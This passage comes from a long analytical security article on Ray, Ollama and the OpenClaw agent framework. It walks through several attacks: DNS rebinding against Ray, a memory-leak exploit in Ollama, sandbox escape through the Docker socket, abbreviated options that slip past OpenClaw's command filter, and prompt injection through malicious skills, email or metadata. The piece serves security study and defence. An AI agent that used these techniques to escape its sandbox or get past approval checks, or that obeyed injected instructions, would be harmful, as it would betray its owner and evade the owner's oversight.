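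To stay hidden, the attackers limited some of their programs to about 60% of a cluster's processors and kept their GPU use out of Ray's monitoring, so that a busy machine appeared idle. They shut down miners that other criminals had installed on the same clusters. They also used captured clusters to search for new victims, and put a tool for knocking websites offline on some of them.

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers stole credentials that gave them full control of a company's database. On another server, an intruder could reach a compressed 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets, though the researchers don't show that anyone copied it. One captured cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The victim's actual loss depends on how long the miners ran, which is unknown. The campaign may have begun in September 2024.

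### Exposed servers and compromised servers

Oligo's second report is best known for its figure of 230,000 exposed Ray servers. An exposed server has not necessarily been broken into, but the published counts mix exposed and compromised servers and use different units. Censys, a company that scans the internet, gives an independent count in *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024).

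| Date | What the figure covers | Figure | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Compromised clusters | Hundreds | Oligo |
| March 2024 | Compromised servers | Thousands | Oligo |
| 28 March 2024 | Affected hosts worldwide | 315 | Censys |
| November 2025 | Exposed servers | Over 200,000; elsewhere, over 230,000 | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| November 2025 | Vulnerable or compromised servers | "A portion" of those exposed | Lumelsky and Elbaz |

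The 2024 figures may conflict less than they seem to. A cluster can contain many servers behind a single public address, so a few hundred hosts could well give access to thousands of machines. Censys also counted just after Oligo's report, when some owners might already have closed their ports.

The 2025 figures are harder to interpret. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that a few thousand servers were exposed at the time of the first report, which would make the increase at least twenty-fold, but they call it tenfold in a caption in the same report. Some of the 230,000 servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many, and they don't give a number of victims. It is safe to conclude that exposure grew a great deal in under two years, despite the publicity.

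### An attack through the developer's browser

Both campaigns depended on clusters that strangers could reach directly. CVE-2025-62593 let a website gain access to Ray through a developer's own browser, even when Ray ran on a laptop and listened only on localhost, as Anyscale advised.

Ray's developers had foreseen that a website's script, running in a visitor's browser, might try to send a job to Ray. Ray therefore rejected any request whose User-Agent, a line in which a program identifies itself, began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. In a code comment, the developers described this test as "very weak, but hard for a browser to bypass". But a script could bypass it in Firefox and Safari, which follow web standards in letting scripts change their User-Agent. Chrome was safe because of a bug, according to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025).

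A second obstacle was the browser's same-origin policy, which limits how far a script from one website can interact with another. The researchers got past it with DNS rebinding, a technique that browser makers had known about for 19 years. DNS is the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address, and whoever owns a name controls the translation. The attack works like this:

1. A developer with Ray running on a laptop opens a malicious page, or a normal page that carries a malicious advertisement.
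2. The browser asks DNS for the address of the attacker's site, gets the correct one, and loads a script from it.
3. The attacker changes the DNS answer, so that the same name now points to localhost, the developer's own machine.
4. The script sends another request to "its own" site. The name hasn't changed, so the browser allows it, but the request now goes to Ray.
5. The script gives a false User-Agent, and Ray accepts the job and runs the attacker's command.

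The developer only has to visit the page. The attack may take several attempts, and some company networks block it. But it can also go through the browser to reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a private network, including machines that have never accepted a connection from outside.

This undermines Anyscale's 2023 argument more seriously than the ShadowRay campaigns did. Anyscale could fairly say that the ShadowRay victims had ignored the documentation. Here the developer had kept untrusted machines out, but a script from an untrusted website sent the request from the developer's own trusted machine. Ray could not use network location to distinguish the website's requests from the developer's. Requiring a login would block the script, because it cannot read or guess the secret.

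Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the User-Agent test with better checks on where a browser's request comes from. Until version 2.54.0, these checks did not cover deletion requests, so a website could use the same trick to delete jobs or shut down a running service, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026). The flaw did not let anyone run code.

Attackers eventually exploited the browser flaw, and on 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Anyscale's *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) called the listing accurate and confirmed that federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to deal with the flaw. Taiwan's computer emergency team, TWCERT/CC, included it in that week's digest of CISA's additions, *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities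 Catalog(KEV)週報*. A three-day deadline is among the shortest that CISA sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The fix had been available for almost nine months by then, so the victims were people who had not updated, though the listing doesn't show how many there were.

### When the login arrived

Version 2.52.0 also added the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. It uses a token, a long secret that every node and every user's program must send with each request. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) said the feature would ship as "opt-out", meaning on unless the operator turned it off. But it shipped off, and operators had to set a variable to turn it on.

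The old dispute promptly started again when the security company VulnCheck assigned a new number, CVE-2025-34351, to Ray's login being off by default. It credited the report to Jonathan Leitschuh, who had also built the working browser attack. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated the weakness 9.3 out of 10. Within a week, the CVE Program's dispute process had led to the CVE's withdrawal. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons, that the report was not a valid vulnerability under the "vendor's product security model" and that it overlapped with CVE-2023-48022. The first reason means that a vendor can keep a weakness out of the catalogue by stating in advance that its product isn't meant to withstand the attack. This makes some sense, since otherwise every program that runs code on request would need a CVE. But it also means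 that the absence of a CVE shows only that a product meets its maker's threat model, which may not be the user's.

The login was still off by default when CISA listed the browser flaw in August 2026. Ray's developers have since been turning it on by default in stages. Version 2.59 did so for local clusters, according to the documentation for the release that was current in November 2026, and the developers' documentation for version 2.61 describes the login as on by default for all clusters.

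| How the operator starts Ray | 2.52 | 2.59 | 2.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Python script starts a new local cluster | No login | Login on; Ray creates the token | Same as 2.59 |
| By command, on a machine that has a token | No login | Login on | Login on |
| By command, on a machine without a token | No login | No login, but a warning | Ray refuses to start |
| Ray's launcher sets up a cluster on remote machines | No login | No login unless the operator sets it up | Login on; Ray creates and distributes the token |

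The table shows what happens if the operator changes no authentication settings. As of November 2026, the login is on by default for only some users. Someone who runs a script on a laptop gets it automatically, which also blocks the browser attack. A user who has never created a token and starts a cluster by command still gets an open cluster, with a warning in the log. Large remote clusters, the kind the ShadowRay attackers valued most, will not have the login on by default until version 2.61.

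The order makes sense from the developers' side. Ray can create a token on one machine where every program the user runs can find it, but with fifty machines someone has to copy the same token to each one, and any machine without it can't join. Oligo reported in 2024 that Anyscale had postponed the login because it was complex and might break existing set-ups. ROS 2's developers faced the same difficulty with their open default, but Ray's developers have at least committed to a version number for the change.

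### What the operator still has to do

Ray's developers tell operators to keep it on a controlled network even when the login is on. Unless the operator adds encryption, the token travels as readable text, so anyone who can listen to the traffic can copy it, and it never expires. Everyone who uses a cluster has the same token, so operators can't use it to give a student fewer powers than an administrator. Ray also doesn't isolate one person's jobs from another's, so people who must not see each other's work need separate clusters.

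Updating also means finding old copies of Ray, because the login does not protect a cluster that still runs version 2.40. Saglam advises operators to check places they tend to forget, such as saved machine images, automated testing systems and notebooks that have been running for months.

Anyscale was right that operators bear some responsibility for what they connect to the internet, and leaving out the login was a defensible choice for a research group's own machines. That choice became much harder to defend after March 2024, when Anyscale knew that attackers were taking over clusters and that common templates were exposing them. The company quickly released advice and a checking tool, but it took another 20 months to ship even an optional login, and exposure grew greatly during that time. The delay seems more important than whether the missing login deserved a CVE number, since a number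 would not have protected anyone who never ran a scanner.

Ray's documentation divides the work between developers, who write programs that use Ray, and platform providers, who supply the machines and are supposed to secure the network. In a large company these are different people, and the provider can set up secure defaults for the developers. For example, version 3.0 of Red Hat's AI platform restricts network access to Ray clusters by default, according to the company's *Implementing best practices*. A student who rents a few cloud machines for a weekend is both developer and platform provider, and may not know that they are responsible for securing the network.

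## Ollama, a local model server left open to the internet

Ollama is a free, open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. The user types a short command, and Ollama downloads a model and starts a conversation with it. The program takes almost no technical knowledge to use and has spread far beyond developers. Unraid's *ollama*, a page in an app catalogue for home servers, lists more than 188 million downloads. There must be far fewer users, since one machine can download the program many times.

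Wiz's *Probllama* describes Ollama as having two parts, a client and a server. The user types into the client, while the server stores and runs the models in the background. The client sends requests to the server through port 11434, and any other program, such as a code editor or a chat page, can do the same. These requests can make the server generate text, download a model, create a new model from a file, or upload a model to another server.

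Ollama requires no login for any of these requests. On a laptop this is reasonable, because anyone who can send a request has normally logged in to the laptop already, and a second password would have to go into every editor and chat program that uses Ollama. It becomes unsafe when the owner lets other machines connect, because Ollama accepts these requests from all of them. The owner has to know this and add a login using other software, which takes expertise that many people who install Ollama don't have.

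### The desktop program and the container

Published accounts disagree about whether Ollama is open by default. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the security firm Cyera, describes it as listening on all network interfaces, while Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* describes it as listening only on localhost. Both can be right, because there are two common ways to install Ollama.

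The ordinary Ollama program listens by default on 127.0.0.1, the numerical form of localhost, according to its documentation. Other machines can connect only if the user changes a setting called OLLAMA_HOST, usually to 0.0.0.0, which means all network interfaces. Digital Citizen's consumer guide, *How to Expose Ollama to the Network on Windows*, mentions doing this to connect a phone or a second PC, and says it takes under two minutes. A home router usually still blocks connections from the internet, but a rented server with a public address may not.

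Ollama's documentation makes the mistake easy. Its example of how to change settings on Mac and Linux sets OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, and its explanation of how to expose Ollama on a network does not mention that the program has no login.

The other common way to install Ollama is as a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and runs it partly cut off from the rest of the machine. A container has its own localhost, so even the computer running it couldn't reach a server that listened only there. Wiz found in 2024 that the server in Ollama's container listens on all interfaces. Docker, the usual software for running containers, still blocks outside access until the user publishes a port.

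But Ollama's instructions tell the user to start the container with `-p 11434:11434`, which publishes the port. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that this opens the port on all of the machine's addresses, and warns that publishing ports is "insecure by default". Using `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` would restrict the port to the machine itself, although before Docker version 28 other machines on the same local network could still reach it.

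The desktop program is therefore closed to the machine's networks until someone changes a setting, while the container is open to them when someone follows the official instructions. Cyera's description fits only the container. A firewall may still protect either one, but a person who copied the container command never decided whether to expose the server and may not know there was a choice.

A server that listens only on localhost can also become public if its owner forwards outside requests to it. Ollama's documentation shows how to do this with the web server nginx or the tunnelling services ngrok and Cloudflare Tunnel, and none of the examples includes a login. Checking OLLAMA_HOST later would not reveal the exposure, because the variable would still have its safe value.

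### Five counts of exposed servers

Estimates of how many Ollama servers are exposed range from about a thousand, from the networking company Cisco, to 300,000, in Cyera's advisory. *Silent Brothers* reports a much larger study than Cisco's, by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne. The Hacker News (2026) covered that study in January. LeakIX, another scanning company, gives its own result in *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a survey by the security firm Intruder.

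| Source | Date | How it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Searched an existing index of internet devices, then sent a simple test prompt | 1,139 servers, of which 214 answered |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | Added up every host seen in 293 days of scanning | 175,108 hosts |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Took the current result of its own continuous scan | 12,269 servers without a login |
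| Marr (Intruder) | 2026 | Looked for web names such as those beginning "ai." or "llm.", then sent the word "Hello" | Over 5,200 servers, of which 1,652 answered |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Not stated | About 300,000 servers |

The groups were counting different things, so their dated figures don't form a trend. If they did, exposure would have grown about 150-fold in four months, fallen by 93% in the next month, and then grown 24-fold by May, which almost certainly didn't happen.

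The January figure of 175,108 hosts is a running total. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Home internet connections often change address, so if the study identified hosts by address, as scans usually do, it could have counted one computer several times. LeakIX's figure is closer to a snapshot, so it should be compared with the 23,000 rather than the running total. The remaining two-fold difference is not surprising because the scans had different coverage.

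Cisco could find only servers that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had already indexed and recognised. It also treated Uvicorn, a web server for Python programs, as a sign of Ollama. Ollama's own server isn't written in Python, so some of these hits may have been other software in front of Ollama, or unrelated software. Intruder's method misses any server without a name that suggests what it runs, which probably includes most home computers.

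Marr concludes that the problem is growing because 31% of servers answered Intruder's prompt, compared with Cisco's 18%, but the two percentages were calculated differently. Cisco's was out of all the servers it had found, about 80% of which had no model running, whereas Intruder sent its prompt only to servers that listed a model. Leaving out the empty servers would raise the percentage even if nothing had changed. The other 69% of Intruder's servers did not necessarily have a login. Their lists of models were already visible to outsiders, and some may have failed to reply because the model was too slow or would not load.

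Cyera's figure of 300,000 servers is hard to use without knowing how they were counted. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) repeats it as the number of servers that a new flaw "likely impacts", but even if that many were exposed, some would already have had the fix. None of the five groups reports removing honeypots (decoy servers) from its count.

The best estimate of how many servers a stranger could use on a given day seems to be in the low tens of thousands, unless Cyera's figure came from a sound scan. Exposure has probably grown, because SentinelLABS used one method throughout its 293 days and mentions that the number of hosts rose, though it doesn't give a rate.

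### What a stranger can do

The simplest abuse is for a stranger to send the model prompts while the owner pays for the electricity or rented hardware. SentinelLABS points out that companies offering hosted models watch for spam and phishing and can close an abuser's account, but nobody monitors these servers. At least 201 hosts had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules.

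Owners of exposed servers can end up paying for more than electricity. According to Marr, many servers passed requests on to paid models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which made up 518 of the models his team found. An Ollama feature may explain some of them. Once the owner signs in to Ollama's cloud service, the local server adds the owner's credentials to any request for a cloud model, but Ollama's documentation confirms that the local server still requires no authentication. A stranger who can reach such a server can presumably use the owner's account.

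A stranger can also copy the owner's models by having the server upload them to a machine the stranger controls. Copying a public model is pointless, but a model the owner has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on their own data, may be valuable or reveal something about that data. Cisco found models that appeared to be custom-made, some with names that identified the owner. LeakIX describes models that represent months of work but does not document a theft.

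A model with tool calling can output a request for an action, such as reading a file or searching a database. More than 48% of the hosts in the January study advertised this ability, and SentinelLABS considers the combination of tools, exposure and missing authentication the most severe risk it found. However, the risk is easy to overstate. The study took the 48% figure from the capabilities that servers list for their models, and many popular models support tool calling as standard. Ollama also passes the model's request back to the program that sent the prompt, and that program determines whether to carry it out. If a stranger sent the prompt, the request goes back to the stranger's program, and the action is not carried out on the owner's machine.

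The 48% is therefore the share of hosts whose models could use tools. The share with tools a stranger could reach is unknown and probably much lower. The danger is real when the exposed program carries out the actions itself, as an agent such as OpenClaw does. Marr describes an open server running Flowise, a program for building agents, that offered tools for writing files and running code and held a store of saved passwords and keys. Flowise hid the stored values from visitors, but a visitor might still have been able to use them through the bot. Intruder found over 90 exposed Flowise servers.

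One of the Ollama servers answered "Hello" with a message describing an assistant connected to a company's cloud management systems. The connection may be real, or the owner may only have instructed the model to say so. Intruder stopped there for ethical reasons. None of the five groups measured how often strangers had misused the servers.

### CVE-2026-7482

Exposure also makes ordinary coding errors much more dangerous. Cyera found one in the part of Ollama that reads GGUF files, the format whose chat templates attackers have also abused. A GGUF file states the size of each block of numbers it contains, and versions of Ollama before 0.17.1 did not check the stated size against the data. An attacker could use this in three requests:

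1. The attacker uploads a small GGUF file that claims to contain a very large block of numbers.
2. The attacker asks Ollama to create a model from it. While converting the numbers, Ollama reads past the end of the real data into whatever else is in the program's memory, and saves all of it in the new model.
3. The attacker asks Ollama to upload the new model to a server the attacker controls.

The stolen memory can include other people's conversations with the model and the program's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.1 out of 10. Anyone can send the three requests to an exposed server, but the flaw would hardly matter on a laptop that nobody else can reach, because only the owner could send them and would get a file of their own data. A login wouldn't have removed the error, but an attacker would have needed the password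 to exploit it.

The fix came out on 25 February 2026, according to Indusface, but the release notes didn't identify it as a security fix, and the organisation that assigns CVE numbers took two months to respond. Cyera published its advisory on 5 May. For almost ten weeks, operators had no particular reason to install the fix quickly, and attackers could have found the flaw by reading the public code change.

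The Ollama servers most likely to be exposed are also the most likely to be out of date. Ollama downloads updates automatically on Mac and Windows, where it is usually closed to the network, but Linux users must run the installer again and container users must fetch a new image. In May 2024 Wiz reported a flaw, CVE-2024-37032, that let a stranger overwrite files on the server and, in the container version, run code with full administrative powers. The developers wrote a fix in about four hours and released it three days later. Almost two years on, roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers in LeakIX's scan were still running a vulnerable version.

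Cyera does not describe any real attacks that used the new flaw. Some could have gone unnoticed, because Indusface notes that the attack leaves no error in the logs.

### The case for leaving logins to other software

Users have asked for a login since October 2023. According to LeakIX, the maintainers have turned down or left unfinished several contributions to add one. In September 2024 Ollama's founder, who posts as jmorganca, declined a working version and recommended putting a proxy in front of Ollama "for the time being". A proxy is a separate program that receives requests first and passes on only those it accepts. He later said that people need many kinds of authentication, so Ollama should focus on running models and let established proxies handle access. Another maintainer called Ollama an "inference engine" and said that external projects add other functions.

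The argument for leaving authentication to a proxy is stronger than LeakIX allows when it calls the decision negligence. A company usually has its own account system, and a single password built into Ollama would fit badly with it. Proxies have had years of testing and can also encrypt traffic, keep logs and limit how many requests each person makes. A small project that writes its own security code may well write it badly. Most people who run Ollama on a laptop don't need these features.

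Putting Ollama behind a login works well when someone competent sets it up. Google Cloud's *Run LLM inference on GPUs with Gemma 4 and Ollama* tells users to run the Ollama container with OLLAMA_HOST set to all interfaces, the setting that leaves servers open elsewhere. But the same command includes an option that makes Google's platform reject anyone who hasn't proved their identity, so users who copy it get a login without having to understand proxies.

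Most people don't install Ollama behind a proxy. Someone following a two-minute guide, or adding Ollama to a home server from a catalogue, is unlikely to know what a proxy is. The nginx example in the maintainers' documentation sets up a proxy with no login, so a careful beginner could follow the advice to use a proxy, copy that example, and still put an open server on the internet.

The exposed servers belong to hobbyists as well as companies, and some of the companies evidently lacked an expert too. SentinelLABS found 32% of them on the biggest cloud platforms and another 32% on home and telecom networks. LeakIX says the servers "aren't hobbyist setups", but the four largest hosting companies it names account for only a third of the 12,269 it found. LeakIX also claims that "nobody" adds a proxy, but its scan can't show this because a server with a properly configured proxy would not appear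 in the count.

Intruder's survey is a more useful test because it covered several programs in the same sample. Open WebUI, a chat page often used with Ollama, requires an account by default. Of more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers, 24 (about 0.2%) lacked authentication, compared with at least 31% of the Ollama servers. The comparison is imperfect because people install Open WebUI partly to share it and may think more about who will log in, but the gap is so large that the default must explain much of it.

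LeakIX proposes an optional key that the operator can set, but this would probably achieve less than it hopes. People who don't set up a proxy may not set a key either, and optional security has done little for ROS 2 or Ray. A better precedent is Redis, a database that had the same problem and since 2016 has refused connections from other machines unless the operator explicitly allows them. Ollama could similarly require a key whenever it listens beyond localhost, and laptop users would notice no difference. This would not protect servers reached through tunnels, because those requests seem to come from the same machine, and the container would need a key from the start.

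Adding `127.0.0.1:` to the documented container command is a smaller change that would help users immediately. It would keep the port private for everyone who runs Ollama and their other programs on the same machine. People who want to share the port would have to remove that prefix, so they would know they had exposed it.

Ollama's maintainers may feel less pressure to act than other projects did. LeakIX recalls that in January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, whereas an Ollama owner whose models disappear can usually download them again. But as in the dispute over Ray's missing login, leaving security to the operator makes sense only if the operator knows they are responsible for it, and Ollama's main attraction is that people can run it without knowing such things.

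## OpenClaw, a developer's agent adopted by the public

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its owner's computer. The owner texts it through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat service, and it can read email, browse the web, edit files and run system commands. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, started it in November 2025 as a hobby, not as academic research. In *Introducing OpenClaw*, he called it "a weekend project".

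At this stage, the developer could still make the same assumptions as a closed research group. He was the only user, the program ran on his own Mac, the messages came from him, and he knew what the program could do and what it was for. *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, reports that he has acknowledged building it in a few weeks by having an AI write the code, with little testing and little thought for security. That was reasonable for an experiment at home.

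### From a WhatsApp relay to a craze

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the project's names through its version history. The project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for sending WhatsApp messages from the command line. It became Clawdis in December and Clawdbot in early January. Anthropic objected that "Clawdbot" sounded like Claude, the name of its model, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot on 27 January and to OpenClaw three days later.

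By then the project had over 100,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a public bookmark. It gained 25,000 in one day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. It had 196,000 by mid-February, and 363,000 by April according to *From laptop to organization* by the United Nations University (UNU). Stars measure interest rather than use. The security company AISLE wrote in February that millions of people were running OpenClaw, but that figure is hard to verify.

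Many of the newcomers were not developers. Platformer's *Falling in and out of love with Moltbot* describes YouTube videos that advertised it as a tireless assistant, and creators who had bought Mac minis to keep it running all day. When a journalist for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* set it up, the program prompted them for a name, a personality and a "vibe". Installing it still meant typing commands, but cocktailpeanut, in *What ClawdBot (MoltBot) onboarding looks like*, soon offered a version for the app installer Pinokio that needed only a download and two clicks.

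People who knew the software warned about it from the start. A post on Pinokio itself said the bot might delete all of a user's email, message everyone in their WhatsApp contacts (which the post said had already happened to someone), or install an add-on that took over the machine. *Clawd?*, by the marketing agency Arc Intermedia, told readers not to install the program and quoted Steinberger as saying that running an agent with this kind of access to a computer is "spicy". In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* (2026), Steinberger wrote that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default".

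OpenClaw's documentation also had security pages, but Shea-Blymyer, a researcher, told Fortune (2026) in February that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the problems. He also pointed out that giving an agent more access makes it both more useful and more dangerous. A beginner who followed every warning would therefore have had little reason to install OpenClaw.

Steinberger announced in February that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation. OpenClaw made that move in July, according to TechSpot.

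### The path from a message to a command

Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, describe the program's parts and how they pass work to one another. Suppose the owner sends a Telegram message asking the agent to tidy a folder:

1. An adapter, the part of OpenClaw written for that chat service, receives the message. It checks whether the sender is on a list of people who may use the agent.
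2. The adapter passes the message to the gateway, a server on the owner's machine that connects all the other parts. The gateway should accept connections only from programs that present the right token or password.
3. OpenClaw combines the message with the agent's standing instructions, its memory of earlier conversations and any installed add-ons, and sends everything to a language model. Text from the owner and text from strangers can meet here, and nothing reliably tells the model which is which.
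4. The model answers with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. OpenClaw should check that the tool can reach only what the owner intended.
5. If the request is for a command, the gateway forwards it to a process that can run programs on the owner's machine. This process can compare the command with a list of approved ones and ask the owner about the rest.
6. The command runs inside a Docker container if the owner has turned on the sandbox, which is meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine. Otherwise it runs directly on the machine and can reach all the owner's files.

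Each step crosses a trust boundary. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University sorted 470 security advisories (notices describing a flaw) dated between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the boundary that failed.

| Trust boundary | What the check should establish | Advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The connecting program has permission | 121 |
| Message channels | The sender is someone the owner allowed | 119 |
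| Command approval | The owner allows this command | 77 |
| Tools | The tool reaches only what it should | 69 |
| Container | The command cannot reach the rest of the machine | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | The add-on does what it claims | 28 |
| Text given to the model | Only the owner's text counts as an instruction | 11 |
| Other | | 6 |

Command approval and the container are both off by default. The list of allowed senders and the gateway's login therefore provide nearly all the protection for users who change no settings, and these two boundaries had the most advisories.

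The total of 470 partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. AISLE used an AI system to find 15 of the first 73, and Steinberger complains that every CVE against OpenClaw has become "a career trophy". By his count, GitHub received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. The 470 are probably published reports rather than rejected ones, because the number is close to the 535 published two weeks later and outsiders cannot normally read a report until the maintainers publish it.

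### The closed-world assumption

Suwansathit and colleagues trace many of the flaws to a "closed-world assumption". The developers of each part assumed that anything that reached it came from the operator, and the part failed when this was untrue. The laboratories behind ROS and Ray made a similar assumption, although Steinberger was working alone.

For example, OpenClaw's adapter for the chat service Nextcloud Talk accepted a user if either their permanent ID or their display name matched one the operator had allowed. Users can change their display names at any time, so if the operator allowed "alice", any other user of that Nextcloud server could take that name and give the agent orders. Telegram usernames had a slower version of the same problem, because a stranger can claim a username after its owner gives it up. The group found this mistake in 13 of the 190 advisories it had collected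 by February, in adapters for several chat services.

A display name works well for recognising someone in a chat among friends. The developers had deliberately accepted it, and their automated tests checked that a person on the list could get in by name. Since the fix, the corresponding Telegram test checks that a name alone is rejected. The developers also wrote a tool that looks up the permanent number behind each Telegram username on an operator's list, because the fix would otherwise have locked out legitimate users. Operators can still turn on matching by name for several services, using a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

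The sandbox had a less visible flaw. When OpenClaw starts a container, it gives Docker a list of settings, including which of the machine's folders the container may use. OpenClaw did not check these settings because its developers expected them to come from the operator. But a malicious plugin might change them, as might the agent itself if it could write to the configuration. One dangerous setting gave the container access to the channel through which programs control Docker. A program inside the container could then tell Docker to start another container with access to the whole disk, bypassing the sandbox.

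The developers fixed this by adding 691 lines of code and removing six. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the sandbox had depended entirely on Docker's safe defaults, and that OpenClaw did not block settings that overrode them. The fix relies on a denylist of sensitive locations. Denylists did badly against malicious model files, but this one may work better because a computer has far fewer sensitive folders than Python has dangerous functions.

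The command filter relied on the assumption that the text of a command shows what it will do. Many Linux programs accept shortened names for their options, so a filter that blocked an option by its full name let the abbreviation through. The researchers describe two other ways past the filter that worked for unrelated reasons, and the developers fixed each separately. The researchers argue that a longer list of forbidden text will never be enough, because the filter has to determine how the computer will interpret a command.

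Some flaws did little damage alone but could be combined. An attacker who manipulated the model could make OpenClaw connect to a gateway at an address of their choice and send its access token there. With the token, the attacker could log in to the real gateway, if they could reach it, and add their own programs to the list of approved commands. The agent would then run those programs without further approval. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the assumption behind each flaw reasonable where nobody is hostile. The developers have fixed all three flaws.

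### Open gateways

OpenClaw's gateway has a login and listens only on localhost by default, but strangers still got in. Soon after the project became popular, Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln checked several dozen internet-facing copies by hand and found eight with no protection, according to *ИИ-агент или угроза?*.

The cause was that the gateway trusted any connection from its own machine. Some owners had put a proxy in front of the gateway, as Ollama's maintainers recommend for their own program. The proxy ran on the same machine, so if the owner had set it up wrongly, every request from the internet appeared to be local and the gateway let it in. Visitors could read conversations, copy access keys and run commands. One owner had connected a Signal account, and the control page showed the code for linking a new phone to it. Anyone who scanned that code could have taken over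 the account.

OpenClaw's developers have since changed how the gateway treats proxies. According to OpenClaw's security documentation as of May 2026, the gateway doesn't treat a request as local if it comes through a proxy the owner hasn't listed, and it rejects such requests if the login is off.

UNU gives a much larger figure for exposed copies, 135,000 in early 2026. O'Reilly's sample was tiny, and he chose copies that were already reachable without a login, so his eight can't be used to estimate a share of those 135,000. As with Ollama, a stranger who can reach a copy can't necessarily control it.

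The security firm Oasis found that a malicious web page could take over the agent of an owner whose only mistake was a weak password, according to TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw*. The page could connect to the gateway from inside the victim's browser and guess passwords until one worked, then control the agent and read its logs. The attack resembles the one on Ray through a developer's browser, except that Ray didn't require a login. The developers of OpenClaw released a fix within 24 hours. By May, the gateway limited repeated wrong guesses from a browser even on localhost.

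One of OpenClaw's protective features also introduced a vulnerability. The program can run the agent's web browser inside the sandbox, and it starts another local server to control the browser. According to an advisory in GitLab's database, this server accepted requests without a login because the developers had not connected it to the gateway's authentication.

### Skills from strangers

A skill is a folder of instructions that lets the agent do a new task. Users share skills on a public site called ClawHub. A skill's main file contains ordinary English text, which OpenClaw adds to the model's input at the start of each session. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not check where a skill came from or whether anyone had altered it. The model treated a stranger's skill the same way as instructions the owner had written.

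They read the files of one malicious skill. The skill supposedly fetched share prices from Yahoo Finance, but its instructions said users first needed a helper program. The instructions told Windows users to download and run a file, and Mac users to paste a command from another website. Both the file and the command installed malware. The skill itself contained no harmful program for a scanner to find, a trick also used with the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face.

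The paper's abstract describes this attack as running "entirely within the LLM context", which is misleading because, by the group's own account, the agent passed the instructions on and the user carried them out. OpenClaw's command filter never checked the malware because the user ran it separately. An experienced developer might wonder why a finance tool needed an unknown program from a stranger's account, but a beginner would be less likely to question an instruction from their own assistant.

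It is hard to say how common such skills are. UNU writes that 12% of the community skills on ClawHub contained malicious code. For ClawSecure's *OpenClaw Security Audit Finds 41% of Skills Have Vulnerabilities*, the company ran its own scanner on more than 2,890 of the most popular skills. It found flaws in 41% of them and signs of a malware campaign called ClawHavoc in 539.

The 41% is the share of skills with flaws, not the share that are malicious. A skill counts as flawed if, for example, it relies on another package without fixing the version, a common shortcut in legitimate software. The 539 skills, almost 19% of the sample, showed signs consistent with a campaign, but that doesn't establish that they were part of it. ClawSecure published these figures in a press release that promotes its own free audits. The release gives 30.6% as both the share of all findings that were serious and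 the share of skills that had a serious flaw, so at least one of those is probably a mistake.

Automated scanning of skills produces false alarms. Steinberger reports that his team closed more than 700 moderation cases on ClawHub in a month, and that around 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the site's scanner had wrongly flagged. Both useful and harmful skills read files, run commands and contact websites. The evidence supports taking malicious skills on ClawHub seriously, but I would not rely on any of the percentages.

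### Prompt injection and the owner's own mistakes

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. An attacker who knows that an agent reads its owner's email can email it an instruction to forward the inbox elsewhere. The attacker doesn't need to be on the list of people who may command the agent, because the owner asks it to read the mail.

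Willison considered this the most serious risk from the start, and in January he called this kind of software his "current pick for most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). Suwansathit and colleagues describe four advisories in which outside text reached the model through what developers had thought of as plain information, such as Slack channel descriptions, error log headers, and folder names. An attacker who could edit one of these could send text directly to the model.

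A copy of the README from when the project was still called Moltbot recommends Anthropic's Opus 4.5, partly for its "better prompt-injection resistance". A stronger model will probably resist more attacks, but an attacker can keep trying new wording, and the owner can't predict which attempt will work.

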